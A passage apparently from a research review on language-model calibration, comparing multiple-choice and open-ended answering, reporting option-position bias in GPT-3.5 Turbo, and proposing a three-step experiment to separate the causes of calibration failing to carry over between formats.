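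Their other experiments suggest why letters could do badly. All the models they compared were more accurate with options than without, but getting a question right in one format was only moderately correlated with getting it right in the other (0.39 for GPT-4). The order of the options also mattered. On the Chinese questions, when GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a wrong option, it chose the one listed first 41% of the time. After Li, Li and colleagues swapped the first two options, which were both wrong, that share rose to 83%. Part of a letter's probability can therefore reflect its position instead of the answer next to it.

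None of the controlled comparisons so far removes only the list of options while keeping the model, questions and score fixed. BaseCal changes only the model that scores the answer, and the hybrid method of Ren and colleagues changes only the score. Nakkiran and colleagues vary post-training and response style separately, but they use summed probabilities instead of the probabilities of single strings.

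A three-step test with one base model could separate the possible reasons why calibration does not carry over. The model would first choose a letter, then write out the text of one of the visible options, and finally answer without seeing any options. Comparing the first two steps would mainly test the effect of multiplying token probabilities, because visible options leave little freedom of wording. Removing the options would then add the effects of wording and of recalling the answer.
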